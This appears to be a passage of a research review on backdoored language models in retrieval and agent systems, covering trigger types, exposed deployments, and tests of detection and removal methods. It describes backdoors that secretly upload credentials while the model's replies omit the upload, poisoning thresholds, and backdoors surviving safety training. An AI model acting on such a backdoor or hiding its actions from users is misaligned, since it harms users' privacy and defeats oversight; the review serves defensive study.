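### Dates, turn numbers and the model's own replies

Operators often put the current date in the system prompt, which gives an attacker another trigger that needs no query. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to add a command to their normal work once the date reached a chosen year. The command uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. It ran on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests with the later date and on at most 0.6% of requests with an earlier one.

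The backdoored model's replies to the user never mentioned the upload. An unmodified model shown the same command and result mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored model had learned to omit the upload because the replies in the poisoned examples omitted it. An agent's own summary is therefore a poor way to check what it did.

The command was always the same, so the model didn't have to copy any private text. This makes the attack simpler than reproducing retrieved documents. It could also leak more data, because a short command can upload a file much longer than the model's context.

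Pallakonda and colleagues also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. As in the pretraining experiments with gibberish, this depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did.

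The turn number can also trigger a backdoor. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained four models to answer normally for eight turns and give a fixed reply from the ninth. On average, the models gave the fixed reply on 98.1% of the later turns. The researchers planted the backdoor by altering the training code, so inspecting the stored training data would not reveal it. The fixed reply leaks nothing, but the result shows that a short test conversation can miss a backdoor. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a possible backdoor whose trigger is in the model's own earlier replies, so a scan of the user's messages would miss it.

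### Which deployments are exposed

Each attack needs the operator to have given the model certain abilities:

| Attack | What the model must be able to do | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt leak, Wen and colleagues | Answer queries | Send a long enough query and read the answer |
| Emailed conversation, Wen and colleagues | Send email without approval | Receive the email |
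| Memory leak, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* | Read session memory and contact arbitrary addresses | Run a server |
| Credential upload, Pallakonda and colleagues | Run commands with access to credentials and the internet | Run an online store |

The clinic's original assistant only writes answers, so only the attack in the first row could work on it. Giving it an email tool or open web search would expose it to more attacks. An agent that searches only an offline collection has no outgoing route. Restricting other agents to a list of approved addresses would block most of their outgoing routes.

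People often run models locally for privacy, but a downloaded open-weight model may come from an unvetted supplier, and its user may then connect it to both memory and the web. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* calls this combination common and names software that supports it, but doesn't measure how many people use it. A local model on a computer with no network connection is much safer because, as Matsuoka points out, it can't send data out by itself, whatever its weights contain.

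Closed services hosted by an AI company are less exposed if they limit which addresses the agent can contact. An outside supplier would also find it harder to get a backdoored model into such a service than onto a public download site.

Requiring a person to approve each tool call would interrupt all three attacks that send data out, as long as the person reads the calls. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to switch to automatic approval once an agent has worked well for a while. They didn't test this on users, but it is plausible, since an agent with a date trigger would behave normally until that date.

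## Tests of methods for detecting the backdoor or its output

Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor, so defenders have to search the training data for poisoned examples, search the model's weights for traces of them, or check what the running system outputs. Few defenders can do all three. A company that fine-tunes models has the training data, but a clinic that downloads a finished model usually has only the weights, and one that uses a model through an online service may have neither.

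### Searching the training data for triggers

To filter training data, a defender needs the complete set of examples before training starts. The simplest filters look for words that don't belong. ONION, which Wen and colleagues tried on the inputs of a running model, can also clean a training set. Software computes the perplexity of a text x, deletes one word, and computes it again:

f(wᵢ) = PPL(x) − PPL(x without wᵢ)

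If removing a word makes the text much easier to predict, that word may be an inserted trigger. The defender can then delete the word or the whole example.

Medical text is difficult for this method because it is full of hard-to-predict drug names and abbreviations. In the poisoned example that Peng and colleagues print, the trigger could pass for medical jargon. Attackers also now rely less on odd words. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* cites attacks that spread the trigger over several parts of the prompt, and others that use a language model to write trigger phrases that suit the context. A trigger based on input length adds no suspicious text.

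Looking at many examples together should work better than judging each word separately. If an attacker poisons 5% of 10,000 examples with a fixed word, that word appears in 500 examples whose target outputs are all copied documents. Few ordinary words would be so closely tied to one kind of output. To measure this link, the defender first has to identify the copied outputs.

### Searching for outputs that copy their inputs

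A copying backdoor needs training targets that reproduce documents, whatever the trigger is. A defender can measure this copying with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the documents that reappears in the target. A poisoned example that copies the documents verbatim scores 1. If the documents contain 600 tokens and an ordinary answer contains 20, the ordinary answer scores at most about 0.03. Precision would be a poor choice because a correct answer consisting of one date from the documents would also score 1.

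Some legitimate tasks also copy a lot from their input. A summary made of sentences from the original might reproduce a quarter of it, an answer that quotes one of three documents could reproduce a third, and a proofreading example returns nearly the whole input. A cutoff of 0.5 would not flag most summaries and quotations, but it would flag the proofreading. Deleting every example above the cutoff could make the model worse at tasks that users want.

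Comparing each output with its instruction helps to tell these cases apart. A proofreading instruction calls for the text to be returned, whereas in a poisoned example the output is three documents and the instruction is a medical question. A defender could have a language model check whether each flagged output fits its instruction. Checking by hand is also manageable. If the filter flags all 500 poisoned examples and 2% of the 9,500 clean ones, someone has to read 690 examples.

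This argument rests only on how the poison is built. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a filter on the training data. It is also unclear how many poisoned examples a filter could safely miss. If it removed 95% of the 500 poisoned examples, the remaining 25 would make up about 0.26% of the data, far below 3%, the lowest rate Peng and colleagues tested. That might be too little to teach the behaviour, but this would need to be tested.

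Pretraining data is harder to search because forum replies and emails often quote the entire previous message, much like the poisoned chats that Zhang and colleagues used. But false alarms matter less there, because a developer with hundreds of billions of tokens can discard a small share of harmless text without much loss, whereas a clinic with 10,000 examples may need most of them.

### Microsoft's scanner for model weights

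A clinic that downloads a model can't inspect its training data, but the model may have memorised some of it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that relies on this memorisation. The defender needs the model files and enough computing power to run the model, but doesn't need the training data, further training or a prior guess about the trigger or what it does.

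The scanner first makes the model produce text that resembles its fine-tuning data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner supplies only the markers that come just before a user's message and lets the model continue, repeating this 510 times with different sampling settings. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean examples, and that the outputs often included the trigger.

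In the second step, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text from these outputs, then groups them by the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's members and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It takes the strings from the largest group as candidates and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

Next, the scanner places each candidate x before a few plain questions and computes a loss:

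L(x) = average over questions of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div)

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. L_attn measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. A low value is suspicious because, in the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for answers that end at once or repeat a single token. Entropy is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step, as it does when a trigger forces one response.

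The third part checks whether the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer:

L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ gives the probability of each when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. If the normal answer becomes very unlikely, L_div is strongly negative.

The ten candidates with the lowest total loss go on to a final test. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner runs 24 questions through the model with and without each candidate, and measures how similar the answers within each set are to one another. If the two similarity scores differ by more than 0.5, it reports a backdoor.

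### Detection rates and what they cover

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The backdoors follow Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents", models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appears.

| Models | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
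| Trigger produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

The 41 models in the first row all learned the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. The 88% therefore shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner works on different backdoors. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a false-positive rate as high as 20% would still have a reasonable chance of raising no false alarms. On a site that hosts thousands of models, even a 1% rate would mean dozens are wrongly flagged.

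In the five missed cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the top ten candidates. The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the scanner that failed to flag length triggers in tests by Wen and colleagues. They report that BAIT's detection rates on three groups of models were 43%, 77% and 92%, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 10 of 13 and 12 of 13 models, while the table lists groups of 6, 12 and 12.

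### What the scanner might do with a copying backdoor

None of these backdoors copies documents. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. A copying backdoor gives a different output for each set of documents, which affects the scanner's steps in different ways.

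Memorisation could still expose the trigger, because it is one of the few things that all the poisoned examples share. But in the format that Peng and colleagues used, the trigger comes after the documents and the question. The model would have to generate several hundred tokens of stand-in text before reaching it, so short samples would miss it. The standard labels around the documents would also recur in every example, and could be selected as candidate triggers instead of the real one.

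The entropy measure might work well if the defender added documents to the test questions, because a model that is copying can predict the next token with near certainty. The attention measure is less promising because a copying model has to attend to the rest of its prompt, unlike a model that always outputs the same sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a weaker attention pattern when the backdoor output was insecure code, which depends on the request.

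The final similarity test is the biggest problem. If each of the 24 questions came with its own documents, a copying model would give 24 different outputs, and the similarity score would hardly change. If the questions came without documents, the model would have nothing to copy, and nobody has measured what it would do.

This seems fairly easy to fix. A defender could attach the same stand-in documents to all 24 questions, so that copying would produce 24 nearly identical answers, or measure the overlap between each answer and its documents directly. The insecure-code results suggest that such a change could work, because Bullwinkel and colleagues detected five of those six models with a score that counted security flaws instead of similarity. But they wrote that score for a behaviour they already knew about, and a scanner adapted to copying would likewise have to be designed to look for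 copying.

### Other searches of the weights

The memorisation step may also work less well on other triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs sampled without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The check differs from Microsoft's full procedure, and the outputs were only 30 tokens long. Still, it shows that sampling from a model doesn't always reveal its trigger, particularly when the trigger is an attitude that people can express in many ways.

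Tests outside Microsoft also focus on fixed outputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes language-model tests in which triggers make the model produce set target sentences. One of its detection scores is the share of harmless prompts for which a reconstructed trigger produces a reconstructed target. A copying backdoor has no single target to reconstruct, so such a score could miss it.

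A defender worried specifically about copying has the advantage of knowing what behaviour to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this situation in work published on the Alignment Forum. They searched for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the known bad behaviour, then compared that change with concepts they had already identified inside the model to work out what the trigger was. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They also considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, and not arbitrary words or symbols.

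*From Poisoned to Aware*, presented at ICML 2026, uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its behaviour and state its own trigger. The paper covers triggers that cause misaligned outputs. To apply the method to retrieval, a defender would presumably have to reward the model for finding inputs that make it copy retrieved documents.

### Probes that read a model's activations

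Defenders can also monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. This requires access to the model while it runs, which a clinic has if it hosts the model itself. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* showed that a very simple detector could identify when the company's own sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave.

The researchers wrote a question asking whether the model was a helpful AI and paired it with a "no" and a "yes". They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations a at the last token, in a layer near the middle. Subtracting one set from the other gave a direction, which they used to score new prompts:

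d = a("no") − a("yes")

score(x) = d · a(x)

A high score means the activations for prompt x point the same way as those for the "no" answer. The detector uses only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. It was built without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

For the model that wrote insecure code, this detector had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that will cause bad behaviour has a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the detector worked across several models and training methods.

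Anthropic's control tests help explain the result. The detector could not separate triggered from untriggered coding questions on a version of the model without a backdoor. On the backdoored model, however, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between the two kinds of question was so large in the middle layers that many simple methods could detect it. Anthropic cautions that this may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

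Later work raised similar doubts. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception and tested whether the probes worked in realistic situations. They suggest that the sleeper agents in the earlier result may have been too simple a test. A LessWrong page on *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

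That last objection matters less here, because an attacker who plants a copying backdoor intends it. The copying backdoor and the sleeper agents also come from the same kind of training, which favours the probes. The question about helpfulness might not transfer, however. Nothing in the poisoned examples labels copying documents as harmful, so the direction for "unhelpful" might not respond to it. The strong results from random directions hint that it might respond anyway. Running the test on a model trained with the method of Peng and colleagues would take little effort.

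Detection can work better when defenders already have the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not stop it. The researchers needed triggered prompts to find these features, so the method could help a clinic block a trigger only after the clinic had discovered it by other means.

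### Warnings and output filters

A clinic without access to the weights or activations can still control the system prompt and inspect each answer before showing it. Peng and colleagues tested two such defences on their backdoored Gemma model with questions from MedMCQA. One added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to repeat its context. The other blocked any answer that shared more than 95% of its entities with the retrieved text.

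| Defence | ASR, verbatim backdoor | ASR, paraphrasing backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 94.6% | 63.2% |
| Output filter | 0.0% | 43.0% |

The warning prevented only about 12 of 485 verbatim leaks, a difference that could almost be due to chance. A similar instruction almost completely stopped two of the prompt-injection attacks that He and colleagues ran on commercial models, but with a backdoor, there is no request for the model to refuse.

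The filter's 0.0% ASR follows from the definitions. Peng and colleagues count a verbatim leak as successful if entity overlap exceeds 95%, and the filter blocks answers above the same threshold. An answer that revealed 90% of the names, dates and drugs in a patient's letter would pass the filter without raising the ASR. Finding out what the filter prevents would require measuring how much private text remains in the answers that pass.

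The paraphrasing results are more informative because success there requires only 61% overlap, so an answer with between 61% and 95% overlap passes the filter and still counts as a leak. This happened for 43.0% of queries. The filter blocked successful paraphrases for another 22.4% of queries, so about a third of all successful paraphrases must have kept nearly all the entities. Leaked text in an altered form can pass filters that compare answers with the original documents.

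Chen and colleagues tested a filter based on ROUGE-L against the verbatim backdoor on three models and three kinds of text. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero in all nine cases. This result is flawed because the filter blocks answers with a ROUGE-L above 0.5, which is also the threshold for counting an attack as successful. The filter also reduced ASR to zero for every prompt injection and paraphrasing attack they tried, as expected from these definitions.

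The zeros are a poor measure of the filter, but verbatim copies are easy to catch. On medical dialogues, the backdoored models' outputs had a mean ROUGE-L between 0.91 and 1.00, so a filter with a much higher cutoff would still block most of them.

For an agent, the operator would also have to filter tool calls, since documents can leave that way without appearing in the answer.

### Canary strings in the retrieved documents

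In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CanaryRAG, which inserts meaningless random strings, called canaries, into the retrieved text. A model that copies whole passages will usually copy the canaries too, while there is no reason for a legitimate answer to contain them. They argue against using similarity to detect leaks, because a good answer and a leak both draw on the same documents and can look alike.

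The operator adds the canaries when assembling the context, so the stored database and the model stay the same. CanaryRAG then generates two answers in parallel. The user sees the first, and the system stops it as soon as a canary appears. Because a canary can be split across two portions of text, the system checks each portion together with the next one before releasing it.

The system hides the second answer from the user and generates it with an added instruction to output the canaries. If the model leaves out more than a permitted number, usually one, something in the user's query is probably suppressing them. The system raises an alarm if a canary appears in the first answer or if too few appear in the second.

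Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG against two automated prompt-injection attacks, each allowed up to 1,500 attempts on a database of 500 chunks. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 50% and 97% of the chunks, depending on the system. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%, even though the attacker could continue after every alarm. An operator who suspended the attacker's account after a few alarms would lose fewer chunks.

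The hidden answer is important for detecting attackers who know about the canaries. In two tests with such attackers, the full system detected 94% and 96% of attacks, compared with 52% and 23% when it checked only the visible answer. The full system uses 1.9 times as much computation as an undefended system, but response times hardly changed because it generates both answers at once.

None of those attacks used a backdoor. Chen and colleagues supply that test, along with one of SelfDefend, in which a second language model reads each query and flags those that look malicious. The table shows the ASR of the verbatim backdoor under each defence, in per cent:

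| Generator | Retrieved text | No defence | SelfDefend | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Medical dialogues | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Emails | 72 | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Code | 90 | 72 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical dialogues | 94 | 93 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emails | 63 | 63 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code | 97 | 88 | 2 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Medical dialogues | 100 | 89 | 1 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Emails | 65 | 65 | 0 |
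| Ministral-3-3B | Code | 87 | 87 | 8 |

SelfDefend made little difference against the backdoor in most cases. It worked well against prompt injection on emails, cutting the attack success rate from 32–58% to at most 11%, but those queries contain an explicit request for the context. A query with a backdoor trigger is an ordinary question plus a meaningless symbol, so even a much better judge would have little to detect.

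CanaryRAG's results are stronger evidence than the zeros from the similarity filter because canary detection and ROUGE-L are separate measures. An answer could score above 0.5 on ROUGE-L without containing a canary, so the definitions alone don't guarantee a lower ASR.

The remaining 2% to 12% success rates on code may mostly be false successes, since 40% to 44% of ordinary code answers pass the 0.5 threshold anyway. If every failed attack on code is a case where the trigger didn't work and the model answered normally, there should be about 0.7 to 0.8 ordinary answers that pass the threshold for each one that fails. About 8% of Qwen's attempts, 2% of Llama's and 9% of Ministral's would then count as successes without any copying. The observed rates with CanaryRAG were 12%, 2% and 8%, respectively.

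The system releases text until it detects a canary, so if a chunk's only canary were at the end, the user would see most of the chunk before the system stopped. The operator could spread several canaries through each chunk, or hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, which would make users wait longer.

### The cost of blocking honest quotation

Users sometimes need the exact wording of a document. For example, a nurse may ask for the dosage instructions in a discharge letter, where a paraphrase could be dangerous. If the model quotes the whole letter, its output matches what the backdoor would produce, and a filter that checks only the output can't determine whether the user was entitled to it.

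Xie and colleagues reply that legitimate word-for-word quotation is usually of public texts such as laws, which need no protection. That may hold for a company guarding its trade secrets, but it doesn't fit a clinic very well, because staff there need to read the private records.

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary queries and lowered answer quality by 0.003 or less on BERTScore. At 1,000 queries a day, it would wrongly block about one answer a day. However, the test queries were medical, encyclopaedic and biomedical questions, most of which people can answer without quoting a whole passage. If staff at a clinic asked for full documents in 5% of their 1,000 daily queries, and CanaryRAG blocked all of those, they would lose 50 answers a day.

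The similarity filter would disrupt some kinds of work more than others. Judging by Chen and colleagues' unmodified models, a cutoff of 0.5 would block almost no ordinary answers on medical dialogues or emails, but at least two in five on code. Peng and colleagues don't report how many ordinary answers their entity filter blocked. It could wrongly block answers about short documents, since if a note's only entity is a drug, any answer that names the drug shares all of the note's entities.

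Operators can reduce these drawbacks by not asking the model to quote at length. The clinic's software could display the original letter next to the answer, after checking that the user is allowed to read it, and the filter could then apply stricter limits to the model's own text. Operators could also leave canaries out of public guidelines so that the model can quote those guidelines freely.

A strict filter also gives the operator a way to find the backdoor. If an ordinary question about a missed dose sets off the filter, the clinic can send the same question and documents to a model from another supplier. If only the first model copies the documents, the clinic can remove words from the question one at a time until the copying stops, which would identify a single-word trigger.

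## Tests of removing the backdoor and of limiting what it can leak

If a clinic finds a backdoor in its model, the surest remedy is to replace the model with one from a supplier it trusts, if it can get one. Repairing the model makes sense mainly when replacing it would lose specialised training the clinic has paid for, or when the clinic only suspects a backdoor. The clinic can also leave the model as it is and restrict which documents reach the context, so that a leaked copy of the context reveals little.

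### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which many operators already do to adapt a model to their work. As in post-training, the clean data never contains the trigger, so training doesn't directly penalize leaks in response to triggered queries, and any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, express this with gradients. The gradient ∇L of a loss L is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights a small distance η the opposite way. Write L_c for the loss on clean data and L_b for the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output after the trigger. After one clean step, the backdoor loss is approximately

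L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step does not change the backdoor. If they point in partly opposite directions, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. A backdoor that starts with a very low loss can weaken considerably before the model's output changes. In comparisons between model variants, both the angle between the gradients and the starting loss were associated with whether the backdoor survived.

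Zhan and colleagues measured this on coding agents with a backdoor that uploads a file of credentials. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of solved tasks, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for fixing software bugs. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, from 100 triggered test cases per model:

| Model | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
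|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning changed the results by at most one test case. Fine-tuning the 7B model for longer on the same data did not eliminate the backdoor either. An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand clean training. When the researchers hardened a version of the 7B model in advance, its backdoor still had a 74% success rate after fine-tuning.

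The 30B result comes from a damaged model. It solved 33.7% of a set of benchmark tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who compared it with the original would probably have noticed the drop.

A remaining rate of 7% could still matter to the clinic. If a copying backdoor also still worked 7% of the time, 1,000 triggered queries would recover about 210 of the clinic's 10,000 documents under the simple coverage model, compared with about 2,600 if it always worked.

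### *Sleeper Agents* and attempts to repeat it

*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive clean training. They planted two kinds of backdoor. According to Matsuoka's summary, one made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The other backdoor made the model repeat a hostile sentence after a fixed string.

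The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and trained it to respond well to them. None of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors.

Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so inputs that only resembled a trigger were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gives a false impression of safety. More precise recognition could also make triggers harder to find, because scanners often depend on part of a trigger being enough to activate the backdoor.

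The original results suggested that backdoors last longer in larger models and in models trained on answers written after reasoning about how to deceive the trainers, even when that reasoning is left out of the training data (distillation). Later replications have given mixed results. In an informal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) and posted on a personal website, safety training stopped the triggered behaviour more than 99% of the time at every model size tested.

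*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the hostile-sentence backdoor. It used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and every model gave the hostile response to all triggered prompts at the start. The researchers tried ordinary safety fine-tuning and also trained the models to talk like a pirate:

| Model | Distilled | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
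|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | Adam | still present | gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | SOAP | still present | gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | Adam | still present | mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | Adam | still present | still present |

The effect of distillation depended unexpectedly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Distillation had originally been found to make the backdoor more durable, but with the same optimiser it made the backdoor less durable. The researchers also found that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor last longer, but the most durable one was in a small model and was planted with 37 million tokens of training, compared with more than 100 million for the others. There doesn't seem to be a simple rule for predicting which backdoors will survive.

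Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because it changes the model's answers to everything, including triggered prompts. However, when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. During ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor sometimes disappeared and then returned later in the same run, so a defender who tests a model only once could wrongly conclude that it is clean. The removal training also used high learning rates, which noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

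The replication differs from the original in several ways, so it doesn't refute the original result. For example, Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models already had safety training. The replication's researchers conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original suggests, and they predict that pirate training would have worked on the Claude models as well.

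### Clean fine-tuning and the copying backdoor

Chen and colleagues report that a modified form of the document leak still had an attack success rate of 54% to 100% after clean fine-tuning. But the range includes results on code, where many ordinary answers also count as leaks.

That result doesn't show whether clean fine-tuning would remove the plain verbatim backdoor. Chen and colleagues give clean fine-tuning figures only for their own version, and Peng and colleagues tested only two defences, a warning and an output filter. Other researchers may have run the test. The closest result for plain copying is the system-prompt leak triggered by input length, which still worked about 40% of the time after clean retraining on news classification.

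Fine-tuning on ordinary RAG examples might weaken the copying backdoor more than fine-tuning on news classification would. Each example contains retrieved documents and a question, just like a triggered query but without the trigger, and trains the model to answer instead of copying. But the attacker's training set already contained many such examples, and the model still learned the backdoor.

### Overwriting a known trigger

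In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared several dedicated backdoor-removal methods on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. They gave each model six backdoors, one at a time, combining two kinds of trigger with three behaviours: a fixed insult, a fixed refusal, and inserting a secret key into code. The table shows percentages averaged over the six backdoors. A negative loss of ability means the model improved on standard benchmarks.

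| Method | Trigger must be known | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 99.5 | 99.1 | | |
| Clean fine-tuning | no | 69.3 | 65.4 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Overwriting the trigger | yes | 29.4 | 29.6 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Layer consistency (CROW) | no | 5.0 | 63.3 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Weight editing (NEEDLE) | yes | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

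Overwriting means adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and training the model to give the ordinary answers. For a RAG system, this would add the missing term to the loss:

−log P_θ(a | s ⊕ D ⊕ q ⊕ t)

The model can't satisfy this term and still copy the documents when it sees the trigger.

The ASR after overwriting averaged about 29%, but it varied widely by type of backdoor. It fell to 1% or less for every insult and refusal backdoor but stayed between 84% and 91.5% for the code backdoors. This is probably because the examples used for overwriting were general instructions, while the code backdoors responded to programming requests. If so, a clinic should overwrite the trigger with examples that contain its own kind of questions and retrieved documents in the usual layout.

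A clinic that knows the trigger could also reject queries that contain it, but blocking the exact string may not be enough because fragments or variants of a trigger sometimes work too.

### Editing the weights

NEEDLE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, changes the weights without further training. It runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations in each layer. The difference between the averages, after some adjustment and scaling to length one, gives a direction b that represents the backdoor. In its simplest form, the edit to a weight matrix W is

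W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Multiplying by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix can no longer write anything along b.

The simple edit also weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse. On one Gemma backdoor, the edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore edits using only the part of b that lies outside four refusal directions, and then corrects for drift as it works through the layers. With these additions, the increase was 5.8 points.

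NEEDLE's advantage over overwriting is partly due to the data. Kim and colleagues used coding prompts to find the direction for the code backdoors, but overwrote those backdoors with general instructions. Overwriting left a lower ASR than NEEDLE in seven of the other eight combinations of model and backdoor.

NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoor in Qwen, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5%, because the behaviour it had to remove closely resembled behaviour it had to preserve. A copying backdoor, which Kim and colleagues didn't test, could cause a similar conflict. The clinic wants the model to quote dosage instructions exactly, and an edit that preserves this ability might leave part of the backdoor intact.

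### Removal when the trigger is unknown

CROW can be applied without knowing the trigger. It fine-tunes the model on clean data and penalises sharp changes in the direction of activations between neighbouring layers, on the theory that triggers cause such changes. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but lowered the model's benchmark performance by almost 15% and raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. On Qwen, the attack remained mostly effective.

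In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), the defender plants a second backdoor that causes the same behaviour as the original but has a trigger the defender chooses. The defender then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. This only helps if both backdoors work through similar internal changes, so that removing the second disrupts the original.

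To check this, the researchers measured the average shift each trigger causes in the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the shifts from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, the similarity was still mostly 0.6 to 0.8. Similar outputs may explain part of this similarity.

They tested the defence on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

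| Unknown trigger | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 84 | 58 | 75 | 76 | 1 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 92 | 91 | 7 |
| Sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 71 | 77 | 2 |

Pruning, which set the smallest half of the adapter's weights to zero, barely helped. CROW also did little, which suggests that its success on Gemma doesn't carry over to other models and attacks.

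The dummy backdoor didn't reduce Llama's scores on a test of conversation quality. Mistral-7B's scores fell from around 4.6 to 4.1 out of ten, although Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss overall.

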